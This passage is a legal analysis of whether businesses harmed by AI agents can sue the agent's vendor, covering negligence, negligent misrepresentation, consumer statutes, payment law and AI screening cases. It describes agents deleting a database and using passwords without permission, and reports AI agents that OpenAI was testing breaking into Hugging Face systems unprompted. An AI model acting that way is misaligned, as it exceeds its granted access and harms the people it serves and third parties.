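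Gary Leff, who writes about air travel, thinks CrowdStrike has the stronger legal argument and that this is a problem. In View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, he objects that the court's reasoning could protect any company in an airline's supply chain, and he doubts it makes sense to let Delta sue but not its passengers. The difference between their positions is smaller than it looks if Delta's contract limits its recovery to a few million dollars.

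### Outages and breaches at other vendors

#### CDK Global

Car dealerships across the United States use CDK Global's software to handle sales, repairs and parts. A cyberattack took it offline in June 2024. Mills Enterprise Holdings, a dealership group, claimed on its insurance for lost business, and its insurer, Travelers, then sued CDK in Mills's place. White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* reports that in 2025 a federal court in Illinois barred the negligence and other tort claims because the damage was purely economic and none of the exceptions in Illinois law applied.

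Mills was a direct customer, so the ruling left it with a contract claim. A business further down the chain would lose the tort claim and have no other claim to bring. Some claimants in another case may be in that position. The complaint by Manderbach Ford (2024) and others lists a car broker in California and two repair shops in Oklahoma as claimants, alongside a Pennsylvania dealership. That suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on duty or economic loss.

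#### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes payment claims from doctors and hospitals to insurers. A cyberattack in February 2024 shut down that service, and the attackers stole the personal data of a large share of Americans. Medical practices went unpaid for weeks, and some sued.

On 19 December 2025, in *In re Change Healthcare, Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a federal court in Minnesota let the practices' main negligence and contract claims proceed, according to the law firm Garfunkel Wild. The court dismissed only narrower negligence claims that treated a breach of federal privacy or consumer protection law as proof of carelessness. Neither a lack of duty nor the economic loss rule defeated the core negligence claims at this stage. Because late payment is a purely economic loss, this is the most encouraging result here for a business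 harmed by an outage.

The Change Healthcare ruling has limits as a precedent for the rental businesses. At least some of the practices alleged a direct relationship with Change Healthcare, as the surviving contract claims show. Minnesota's economic loss rule is also unusual because a statute ties it to defects in goods, though practices in other states may be subject to their own state's law.

Patients were the customers' customers, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota addressed their claims in a separate order on the same day. MLex's *Change Healthcare data breach claims narrowed, not eliminated, by US judge* reports that Judge Donovan Frank left part of the litigation over the attack standing. The patients' case may not help a rental business whose records disappeared, because the patients complain that their private information was exposed, and a duty to keep information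 secret does not obviously include a duty to keep it available.

#### Why leaked data is treated differently

In Illinois, negligence claims over data breaches depend heavily on whether courts find a separate duty. Duane Morris' *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2024) describes a state appeals court ruling that let breach victims sue in negligence for their financial losses. The court found a common-law duty to protect their personal information, so the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. The Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog argues that Illinois has no such duty and that the rule would bar the claim even if it did. It relies on Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets (2018), in which a federal appeals court rejected claims by banks that had to replace customers' cards after hackers attacked a supermarket chain.

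Another group of banks did better against a vendor, Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops. Hackers broke into Heartland's systems, and the banks that had issued the cards paid for the fraud and for replacement cards. The banks had no contract with Heartland, but in Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems (2013), the Fifth Circuit applied New Jersey law and held that the economic loss rule did not justify dismissing their negligence claim. The court reasoned that Heartland's liability had a limit because it knew which banks a breach would harm, and that the banks might otherwise have had no remedy.

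New Jersey's approach comes from People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail (1985), in which an airline lost business because a chemical leak from a railway tank car forced it to evacuate its terminal. The state's highest court allowed the airline to sue because it belonged to an identifiable group that the defendants had particular reason to expect to harm. The 200 customers on the deployer's list fit that description well if the vendor knew or should have known what the deployer's software did and whom it served. Most states have not adopted this test.

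### What these cases predict for the rental businesses

The Airline Deregulation Act does not cover car rental, so a court hearing the booking example would have to decide the question that *Del Rio* left open. If the agent was a coding tool that only the deployer's engineers used, most courts would probably dismiss an ordinary negligence claim for lost bookings. New Jersey is the clearest exception. Elsewhere, the rental businesses would do better to plead that the agent destroyed reservations they owned. Because that argument is largely untested, it could survive an early motion to dismiss in some courts, but a narrow win would cover only the bookings that depended on those records.

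*Delta* would not help the rental businesses much with claims that require intent. People at CrowdStrike decided to release the update, and Delta could point to a setting that disallowed automatic installation, whereas nobody at the vendor decided to wipe the deployer's database. The rental businesses would need evidence that the vendor knew its agent was using passwords without permission, and they would normally get the vendor's internal records only after a claim had survived dismissal. Published incidents such as PocketOS are therefore important, because the businesses can cite them in a complaint without the vendor's cooperation.

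A settlement is more likely than a judgment, but vendors have more reason to settle with their own customers than with third parties. After the outage, CrowdStrike gave customers concessions such as extra products. It reports that it also made settlement offers to some of them, and that its insurance covered these in full. United Airlines' insurer now argues that other parties have already fully compensated United for its losses from the outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The deployer in the booking example could ask its vendor for similar treatment and pass some of the money on, but it pays the vendor only $5,000 a month, so it has far less bargaining power than an airline.

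## Suing the vendor for negligent misrepresentation

Many states that otherwise block negligence claims for pure economic loss make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, the tort that Moffatt used against Air Canada. It covers people who lost money because they believed a careless false statement. Farnsworth counts about 1,000 uses of the phrase in American case law before 1980 and about 25,000 in the next 35 years.

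The booking example does not fit this claim, because the agent wiped the records without telling the rental businesses anything. Suppose instead that the agent answers their questions inside the booking software. One Friday it wrongly tells each of the 200 businesses that its fleet is fully booked for the next two weeks, so they turn customers away. As before, each loses $15,000 and the contracts have the same caps.

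### What a claimant must show

Courts usually start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an American Law Institute summary from 1977. vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a guide to Arizona law, reprints the section in full. It requires a claimant to show that:

1. the defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, or in a deal in which it had money at stake;
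2. it did so to guide others in their business transactions;
3. it failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information;
4. the claimant justifiably relied on the information and lost money as a result;
5. the claimant belonged to a limited group that the defendant meant to guide, or that it knew someone else would pass the information to;
6. the claimant relied on the information in the transaction that the defendant expected it to influence, or in a very similar one.

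The defendant need not have lied or even suspected a mistake. An honest but careless answer is enough.

Section 5 of the newer Restatement, which Farnsworth drafted, keeps most of this wording. Like section 3, it leaves careless statements between contracting parties to contract law, so a rental business could sue the vendor under section 5 but not the deployer.

Defendants are liable only for the kind of risk they gave information about. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (Gergen, 2011) gives the example of an engineer who carelessly reports that a house has sound foundations. The buyer loses the whole value of the house because the soil is contaminated. The engineer is not liable for that loss because he never undertook to advise on contamination. The rental business that turned customers away did what anyone would expect after hearing that its fleet was full. If it had borrowed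 money to buy ten more cars, the vendor could reply that the agent's answer was about bookings, not about whether to expand.

### Who can sue

The American version of the claim began with Glanzer v. Shepard (1922). A seller hired Shepard to weigh beans that Glanzer Bros. was buying. Shepard overstated the weight, and Glanzer overpaid by $1,261.26. The trial court let Glanzer recover as a third-party beneficiary of the weighing contract. New York's highest court upheld the result for a different reason. Judge Cardozo held that Shepard owed the buyer a duty of care because Shepard had issued the weight certificate knowing that Glanzer would rely on it when paying.

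Nine years later, Cardozo refused to extend that duty to the auditors in *Ultramares v. Touche*. Touche had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and gave it 32 copies to show to banks and other businesses. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Touche knew that somebody would probably rely on the accounts, but not who or for how much. Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Gergen points to a less famous passage where Cardozo distinguished *Glanzer* because the auditor and the lender had no contract or anything close to one. Gergen takes this as a sign that Cardozo saw the bean weigher's duty as essentially contractual.

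American courts have since developed three main tests for who can sue. Gergen cites a 1998 survey of the rules for accountants in 36 states. Eighteen states claimed to follow the Restatement's limited-group test, and 13 required a contract or something close to it.

New York is the leading example of the stricter approach, often called near-privity. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the state's highest court required that accountants know their report will serve a particular purpose, know that a particular party will rely on it for that purpose, and do something that links them to that party. The lender lost because the accountants had never dealt with it. In a companion case, a bank could sue accountants who had repeatedly discussed the borrower's finances with it.

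California uses a version of the limited-group rule. In Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), investors sued the auditor of Osborne Computer after the company went bankrupt. The California Supreme Court held that outsiders could not sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. They could sue for negligent misrepresentation, but only if the auditor meant to influence them in a specific transaction.

A few courts have allowed suits by anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable. *Torts-Negligent Misrepresentation-Abolition of the Privity Requirement* (Irish, 1963) describes a Tennessee case in which a draftsman carelessly left geological information out of an engineering report. A tunnelling company that relied on the report took three weeks longer than planned. A federal trial court ruled for the company, but an appeals court reversed in 1964. New Jersey's highest court adopted a foreseeability test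 for auditors in 1983, and the state's legislature replaced it with a stricter rule in 1995.

| Test | Who can sue | A rental business wrongly told that it is fully booked |
|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | A known party with some direct link to the defendant | Has a claim only if the agent's messages count as the vendor's own dealings with it |
| Limited group (section 552; *Bily*) | A member of a limited group that the defendant meant, or knew someone else meant, to guide | Has a good argument, because the vendor knows that the deployer's customers will ask the agent about bookings |
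| Foreseeability (a few courts) | Anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable | Has a strong argument, but so might a travel agency that heard the same news second-hand |

#### A group without names

The vendor probably doesn't know the names of the deployer's 200 customers, but under section 552 it doesn't have to, as *Bilt-Rite Contractors, Inc. v. The Architectural Studio* (2005) illustrates. An architect drew plans for a new school in Pennsylvania, and the school district gave them to builders preparing bids. Bilt-Rite won the contract at about $16.2 million. According to its complaint, the architect had said that builders could use normal methods for the aluminium and glass walls, but the work needed special methods that cost far more.

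The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let Bilt-Rite sue the architect for negligent misrepresentation. It formally adopted section 552 and held that neither the lack of a contract nor the economic loss rule blocked the claim.

One of the illustrations published with section 552 is almost identical to the case of an agent that misinforms a deployer's customers. A city tells its engineers that bidders will use their report on rock and soil, and the report turns out to be wrong. The winning contractor and its subcontractor can both sue the engineers, who had never heard of either. A supplier is not liable merely because it knows its information might be repeated to anyone. The deployer's customers resemble the bidders, because the agent's job is to answer their questions.

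This claim is less promising in Texas. In *LAN/STV*, the light rail case, the state's Supreme Court overturned a judgment that was also for negligent misrepresentation by an architect, so the two courts disagreed on very similar facts. Texas accepts section 552 in other settings, and a rental business there would have to argue that *LAN/STV* applies only to construction projects, where everyone expects a chain of negotiated contracts.

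### Invited reliance

Gergen led the American Law Institute's project on economic torts before Farnsworth, and resigned in a disagreement over whether negligent misrepresentation belongs with negligence or contract. He argues for contract because he thinks the duty comes from invited reliance, the idea behind section 6. Someone who invites others to rely on information takes on a duty to be careful about it, but does not promise that it is true.

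This explains some results that foreseeability can't. A mortgage lender may inspect a house carelessly, knowing that the borrower will rely on its report. Courts generally hold that the lender owes the borrower no duty, because it inspected the house to protect its own loan. But in Rozny v. Marnul (1969), a surveyor gave a builder a plot plan marked with an "absolute guarantee for accuracy", and the builder passed it to a buyer the surveyor had never met. The Illinois Supreme Court let the buyer sue. Gergen's explanation is that the guarantee made the surveyor appear to want any reader to rely on the plan.

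Farnsworth also treats invited reliance as the core of the claim, so the disagreement would change few results. It matters most for disclaimers. Someone who supplies information can often avoid liability by warning the recipient not to rely on it, much as a party to a contract can limit what it promises. But a driver can't escape liability by putting a sign on the car that tells other road users not to rely on careful driving.

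### Mistakes told to everyone

A client who loses money because an adviser gave them the wrong share price may have a claim, but if a newspaper misprints the same price, thousands of readers may lose money and none of them can normally sue. Farnsworth admits this is arguably perverse but defends it on practical grounds. Someone who speaks to a few people can estimate how much a mistake might cost them and take precautions to match, but a newspaper can't. If it stopped printing share prices to avoid the risk, the public would lose useful information.

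Gergen's main example is a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt. Just after midnight on Sunday 7 September 2008, someone clicked on an old article about United's 2002 bankruptcy on a Florida newspaper's website. At that hour, one click was enough to put the article on the site's list of most-viewed stories, where a Google program that searched for news found it. The article had no date, so the program used the one at the top of the web page, 6 September 2008.

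On Monday morning an employee of Income Securities Advisors found the article in a Google search for recent bankruptcies. The employee sent a summary to Bloomberg without reading the article, and Bloomberg published the news without checking it. Automatic trading systems started selling immediately. In 37 minutes United's shares fell from $12.30 to about $3, and the exchange halted trading. United denied the report, and trading resumed at $10.92. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $3 and bought them back at $10.92 would have lost $7,920.

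Several people had been careless, but Gergen thinks it clear that none of them was legally liable. The economic loss rule blocked ordinary negligence claims in almost every state, and the limits on who can sue blocked claims for negligent misrepresentation. He lists the usual policy reasons: one investor's loss was largely another's gain, courts would have struggled to work out who lost what and who was partly to blame, and the total losses might have been more than any of the companies could predict, insure or pay.

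Gergen's own, simpler explanation is that Google, Income Securities Advisors and Bloomberg did not appear to be inviting traders to give the report substantial weight when trading United's shares. That is easier to accept for Google than for Bloomberg, since traders pay Bloomberg for news they can act on quickly. But Gergen also points out that the traders chose speed over checking, and that people early in a chain of news may expect someone later to verify a surprising story.

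A vendor of AI agents can face a large liability even when each statement its agents make has a small audience. When the agent tells a rental business that its fleet is full, only that business has any use for the statement, so the vendor resembles the adviser with one client. But the same vendor may have agents giving millions of different answers a day, so it is no better able than a newspaper to predict what its mistakes will cost. A court that applied section 552 as written would favour the rental business, while one that looked to Farnsworth's reason for the limit would have to take the vendor's total exposure seriously. The vendor could, however, reduce that exposure by charging more for agents that answer questions about money or bookings.

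### An early case about computer error

A 1973 case involved a similar chain of companies. After a school in Fairmont, Minnesota, burned down, the school district found that it was underinsured because someone had miscalculated the building's value. The district first sued the appraisal company, which brought in the data-processing company Statistical Tabulating as a further defendant (*Independent School District No. 454 v. Marshall & Stevens Co.* (1971)). The district later sued Statistical Tabulating directly in Chicago, and Judge William Bauer refused to dismiss the case (*Independent School District No. 454 v. Statistical Tabulating Corp.* (1973)).

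*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) lists the factors the court considered, including whether anyone had guaranteed the figures, whether the company knew the district would rely on them, and whether only a small group could sue. The court also asked whether an innocent party should bear the cost of a professional's mistake and whether liability would encourage more careful checking. These factors come almost directly from *Rozny*, the case about the surveyor's plan, so *Bauer* treated a data-processing company's wrong figure much like a surveyor's wrong measurement.

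The rental businesses would compare themselves to the school district, the deployer to the appraisers and the vendor to Statistical Tabulating. The comparison is good, but the court only allowed the case to continue and did not decide whether anyone had been careless. Statistical Tabulating had also worked on figures for this particular school, whereas nobody at the vendor saw the agent's answers before the rental businesses did.

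Illinois law has also become stricter since then, and now generally requires the defendant to be in the business of supplying information for others to use in their dealings with third parties. Gergen criticises a 1992 Illinois decision that ruled against a hospital on this ground. The hospital had accepted a patient after being wrongly told that the patient had insurance, and the court held that an insurer was not in the business of supplying information. A vendor whose agent mainly carries out tasks could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing from a vendor whose agent answers customers' questions.

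### Applying the claim to an AI agent

#### Whether an action is a statement

Deleting a database is not a statement, and sending money usually isn't either. If an agent pays a rental business's deposit to the wrong account, the business loses money because of the payment itself, not because it believed something false. It would be different if the agent wrongly reported that a driver had paid and the business relied on that report to hand over a car.

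Some courts interpret "information" broadly. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk management, complains that *Bilt-Rite* could turn any error in a building's design into a misrepresentation. But a builder does get information from plans about what to build, whereas the deployer's customers get no information from an agent's command to a hosting company.

The screen that customers see after a deletion might contain a misrepresentation. If the booking software shows every car as free because the reservations have gone, a business may promise the same car to two drivers. It could then argue that it relied on false information about its fleet. This claim would cover the cost of the double bookings but not of reservations that disappeared.

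Section 6 of the newer Restatement, which covers carelessly performed services, is the better basis for suing over losses caused by an AI agent's actions because it does not require a false statement.

#### Who supplied the answer

A vendor would argue that it sold software and the deployer supplied the information. The deployer chose to put the agent in front of its customers, gave it access to the booking records and probably displayed its answers under the deployer's name.

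The rental business has two replies. First, section 552 also covers a defendant that knows someone else will pass its information on, as the architect in *Bilt-Rite* did. Second, a hosted agent resembles Statistical Tabulating more than a calculator, because the vendor runs it on its own or rented computers and sends back a finished answer. The vendor's contract may even help the rental business, because calling the agent a "Service" helps the vendor avoid warranty claims about goods but also makes it look more like a company paid to process information.

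The choice of defendant could depend on what caused the error. If the deployer's database wrongly listed every car as reserved and the agent repeated what it found, the deployer is the more natural defendant. If the database was correct and the agent misread it or invented the answer, the false information originated in the vendor's system. In either case, the model developer would be harder to hold liable, because it may know nothing about the deployer or the purpose of the answer.

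#### Whether the vendor invited reliance

The vendor's marketing would be useful evidence. A vendor that advertises an agent as giving customers accurate answers about availability has shown that it expects them to use those answers. The case is weaker if a deployer adapted a general-purpose agent to handle bookings, especially if the vendor had advised against that use.

Many rental businesses would not know that the vendor exists, because the deployer has put its own brand on the agent. Under section 552, this need not defeat the claim. It is a bigger problem on Gergen's account, where the test is how the defendant's purpose reasonably appeared to the person relying on the information. A business that has never heard of the vendor would find it hard to argue that the vendor appeared to invite anything. In New York, the lack of a link between the vendor and the business would probably defeat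 the claim unless the court attributed the agent's messages to the vendor.

#### What care means for generated text

A bean weigher can take care by checking the scale before signing a certificate. No person checks an agent's answer before the customer reads it, so a court would have to look at how the vendor built, tested and monitored the agent. Kingston summarises the legal writer Gerstner's list of ways an AI developer could be careless, such as missing detectable errors, relying on inadequate or outdated knowledge, and giving inadequate warnings. He also discusses Cole, who thinks developers probably have a duty to include simple, inexpensive checks for mistakes in the input.

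One false answer doesn't prove carelessness, because negligence law does not require perfection and language models sometimes produce false statements even when their developers have tested them properly. A vendor whose agent gives one wrong answer in 10,000 might have taken every reasonable precaution. But 200 wrong answers to the same question on the same day suggest a fault in the system that a test could have caught. The vendor could also have made the agent compare the number of bookings with the number of cars before reporting that a fleet was fully booked, which is close to the kind of simple check Cole has in mind.

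#### Disclaimers

A notice beside the chat window is a bigger threat to the claim than the disclaimers in the vendor's contract, which the rental business never accepted. If the notice warns users that the agent can make mistakes and tells them to check important answers, the vendor can argue that it did not invite them to rely on the agent, or that relying on it was unreasonable.

Courts would probably look at whether the notice was realistic. As Gergen describes the law, a disclaimer works if the claimant should reasonably have understood that the speaker was not inviting reliance. A specific warning to confirm availability on the calendar page would satisfy that test if the calendar was correct and one click away. A general disclaimer under every answer is weaker, particularly if the vendor sells the agent as a replacement for looking things up, and weaker still if the claimant could only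 check the answer by asking the same agent.

Even without a notice, a business can't ignore evidence that the agent is wrong. If the agent reports on Friday that every car is out from Saturday morning and the car park is still full on Saturday afternoon, the staff should question the report. A court might allow the claim for the first day's rentals and refuse or reduce it for the following two weeks.

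#### Whether a machine can rely

Some rental businesses might never read the message. Their own software could receive it and automatically close their online booking pages. Reliance normally means that a person believed something and acted on it, so a vendor might argue that nobody relied on the agent.

That argument should usually fail. The business relied on the vendor's information when it set up its software to act on such messages, just as a shopkeeper relies on a thermostat without reading the temperature every hour. The law on electronic contracts already lets a program bind its owner to a deal that no person has reviewed, so it would be odd to say the owner did not rely on false information when the program acted on it.

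The harder question is whether the reliance was justified. The systems that sold United's shares acted on a headline from a public news service without checking whether it made sense. A vendor that provides a data connection specifically so that other programs can read availability has a much weaker excuse, because it invited that use. Gergen accepts that the claim is poorly suited to machines acting on information from other machines. He would leave room for a separate negligence rule to protect especially vulnerable people from clearly unreasonable conduct, but courts have not yet developed one for AI agents.

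### Choosing between the vendor and the deployer

The claim against the deployer is easier to prove. If the deployer promised accurate booking information, the rental business can sue for breach of contract without having to show who wrote the false answer. The deployer would have trouble blaming the software. Hinshaw's *Insurance Agency Potentially Liable for Use of a Cost Estimator Program* describes a similar case, in which an insurance agency's employee used a computer program to estimate a property's replacement cost. The court held that a jury might find the agency liable for a careless estimate, although the agency could avoid liability if the employee was acting within the authority the insurer had given the agency.

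A deployer might instead argue that it only passed on the vendor's information. In Bortz v. Noon (1999), which the court discussed in *Bilt-Rite*, an estate agent repeated a title company's report to a couple that a house's septic system had passed a test. The report was wrong, and connecting the house to the public sewer cost $15,000. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the estate agent had no duty to investigate the report. A lower court had already ruled that the title company and the contractor who repaired the system could be liable. The deployer is in a worse position than the estate agent because it holds the booking records and could have checked the answers against them. The vendor, like the title company, is closer to the source of the mistake.

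The $3,000 cap still limits what a claim against the deployer can recover. A successful claim against the vendor could cover the full $15,000, or the remaining $12,000 if the deployer had already paid $3,000.

| | Deployer, false answer | Vendor, false answer | Vendor, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground | Contract | Negligent misrepresentation | Negligence, or damage to the business's own records |
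| Main obstacle | The contract's cap | Showing that the vendor supplied the answer and invited reliance | The economic loss rule, or proving that the records were the business's property |
| Most that each business could recover | $3,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

In a state that follows section 552, the false answer probably gives a rental business its best claim against the vendor of a customer-facing agent. The claim would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and much of the argument would then be about who supplied the answer. In the deletion case, the business is more like the worker who lost a job over a false drug test. The laboratory's mistake harmed the worker, but the worker never acted on the result, so Gergen sees no possible claim for negligent misrepresentation.

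OpenAI's indemnity makes the deployer cover claims related to the model's output. A clause like that would also apply more clearly to a misrepresentation claim than to a claim over a deleted database, because a chat message is more obviously output than a delete command is.

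## Statutes that reach a vendor without a contract

Judges developed the privity requirement and the economic loss rule, and a legislature can override both rules with a statute that gives someone a right to sue. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, requires companies that compile credit reports to follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate. If such a company carelessly reports that a woman defaulted on a loan and a bank then refuses her a mortgage, she can sue the company for her financial loss, even though she has never dealt with it.

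Courts mostly accept that the economic loss rule does not apply to these claims. In Comptech v. Milam Commerce Park (1999), a tenant sued its landlord under a Florida statute on building code violations. The Florida Supreme Court let the claim proceed, reasoning that courts should not use a judge-made rule to cancel a right the legislature created. A federal appeals court applied the rule to claims under Pennsylvania's consumer protection statute in 2002 but abandoned that view in Earl v. NVR (2021).

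Each statute protects only certain people from certain harms, usually because the legislature was responding to a particular problem. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects individuals, so a car rental company with a wrongly reported debt can't sue under it. As of early December 2026, no American statute appears to give a deployer's business customers a general right to recover income they lost because an AI agent failed. The rental businesses in the booking example therefore need an older statute that happens to cover them.

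### Discrimination by screening software

The best-known case of this kind against an AI vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Federal laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had alleged enough to proceed on the theory that Workday was one. According to his complaint, employers had handed Workday a task they would traditionally do themselves, deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward. She contrasted this with a manager sorting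 applicants in a spreadsheet, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

The statute makes the vendor itself liable as an agent, so an applicant can sue it directly, whereas the agency law discussed earlier makes the principal liable for the agent's conduct.

At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. The main remaining claim was that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

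In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants could join. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse Mobley's request for wider class actions. It argues that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also argues that each employer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she accepts the second argument, applicants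 could still argue that Workday acted as an agent, but few could afford to.

Tenants used a different statute in Louis v. SafeRent Solutions. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a government housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. The management company turned her down because SafeRent's software gave her a low score, and it would not reconsider when she offered references showing that she had paid rent on time for more than 15 years. She and other applicants alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and ignoring the value of vouchers.

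SafeRent replied that landlords decided which applicants to accept. In July 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts let the main claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed, because the act bans discriminatory practices without limiting the ban to landlords. The claimants therefore didn't need Mobley's argument about agents. The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside body had validated the score. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement sets no precedent.

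Neither case helps the rental businesses, because race, age and disability had nothing to do with the agent deleting their bookings. Lin's reasoning applies only where a statute already makes the deployer liable and extends that liability to its agents, so the rental businesses could not rely on it just by showing that the deployer had handed its record-keeping to the vendor. The deployer's main duties to the rental businesses come from its contracts with them, and an agent is not normally liable on its principal's contracts.

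### Consumer protection statutes

Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also cover unfair ones. Some let only people who buy for personal or household use sue. Others are open to businesses, though on conditions that differ a great deal:

| State | Can a business sue? | Must it have relied on a false statement? | What can it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
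| California (Unfair Competition Law) | Yes, if the practice cost it money or property | Yes, if the claim is about deception | Money the defendant took from it, and a court order to stop; no damages |
| Texas | Yes, if it has less than $25 million in assets | Usually; not for unconscionable conduct | Financial losses, up to three times over if the defendant acted knowingly |
| New York | Only over conduct aimed at consumers generally | No, but the deception must have caused the loss | Actual losses |
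| Florida | Yes | No | The lost value of what it bought, not lost profits |
| Massachusetts | Yes | No, but the practice must have caused the loss | Actual losses, up to three times over if the defendant acted knowingly |

Texas has one of the strictest economic loss rules, yet its consumer statute is among the most useful to a small company. A rental business counts as a "consumer" because it buys the booking software, and it doesn't need a contract with the company it sues.

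The obstacle is Amstadt v. U.S. Brass (1996). Homeowners with leaking pipes sued the makers of the plumbing system and its materials. The Texas Supreme Court held that a supplier's deceptive conduct must be connected with the claimant's own purchase, and these suppliers had not marketed anything to the homeowners. The vendor of a back-office agent is in much the same position. A rental business would have a stronger claim if the vendor had promised that its agent could not delete live data and the deployer, with the vendor's encouragement, had repeated that promise when selling its subscriptions.

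A more basic problem in all five states is that an accidental deletion deceives nobody. Massachusetts also bans unfair conduct between businesses, but its courts require something worse than carelessness. A business must also have had more than trivial commercial dealings with the company it sues. The false answer in the previous section, where the agent told businesses that their fleets were full, fits these statutes better. In Texas, a rental business would still have to connect the answer to its purchase, and in New York it would struggle to show that a message to a company about its own fleet was aimed at consumers.

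Public officials can sue under the same statutes even if they have lost nothing. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that Florida's attorney general filed on 1 June 2026, partly under the state's consumer statute. The attorney general is seeking damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But officials choose which cases to bring and what to ask for, and they may not prioritize a dispute over 200 companies' bookings.

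### Payments that go to the wrong account

Legislatures have written much more detailed rules for misdirected money than for deleted data. Suppose the deployer's software also collects drivers' payments and passes them on, and the agent sends $15,000 belonging to one rental business to a stranger's account.

#### Consumers' accounts

Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects people whose bank accounts are mainly for personal or household use. If the agent mistakenly debits a driver's account without the driver's authorisation, and the driver reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, the bank must normally refund the payment in full. The driver doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The rental business isn't protected, because it has a business account.

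The law is less clear when a driver gives a personal AI agent access to a bank account. Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, even if that person went beyond the customer's instructions. The customer remains responsible until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The driver could argue that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. The bank would reply that the driver made the payment using a tool.

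#### Business accounts

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wire transfers and similar payments that a business sends from its account. A bank must refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. But if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the payment was made by an outsider who got no help from the customer's staff or systems, but this would be nearly impossible for a deployer that gave its agent the payment credentials.

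The deployer also has little protection if the account number is wrong. The receiving bank may rely on the number even if the name on the payment belongs to someone else, unless it knows that the name and number don't match.

The deployer can demand the money back from the stranger, because the law generally requires people to return mistaken payments. In 2020 Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million to Revlon's lenders, and some of them refused to return about $500 million. A federal appeals court ruled against those lenders in 2022. This remedy is less useful against a recipient who has spent the money and disappeared.

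The rental business is better off here than in the deletion case. The deployer collected $15,000 on the business's behalf and still owes it that sum, whatever the agent did. The business can argue that it is claiming a debt, not damages, so the $3,000 cap doesn't apply. That argument would be harder to make if the cap were worded to cover liability of any kind.

If the missing payment leads to further losses, such as a cancelled lease on ten cars, the banks will probably not have to cover them. Article 4A excludes consequential damages when a bank mishandles a payment, unless the bank has agreed in writing to pay them. Its drafters had in mind Evra v. Swiss Bank (1982), in which an intermediary bank mishandled a $27,000 payment for the hire of a ship. The company hiring the ship had no contract with that bank. It lost the charter and won $2.1 million at trial, but a federal appeals court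 reversed the award, partly because the bank could not have known how much the company stood to lose.

Regulation E and Article 4A mostly divide losses between banks and their customers, and an agent's vendor is normally neither. Whoever bears the loss still has to rely on contract or negligence to recover it from the vendor.

### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though OpenAI had not told them to. Two suits in San Francisco's state court, neither brought by Hugging Face, now seek to hold OpenAI responsible under statutes.

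#### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

LASST's complaint combines three statutes, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's law against hacking. It sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. It also relies on section 1714.46, the rule from AB 316, to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

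LASST needs an injury of its own to bring such a claim. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. This argument has some support in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose "money or property" when it diverts staff time to counter an unlawful practice. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

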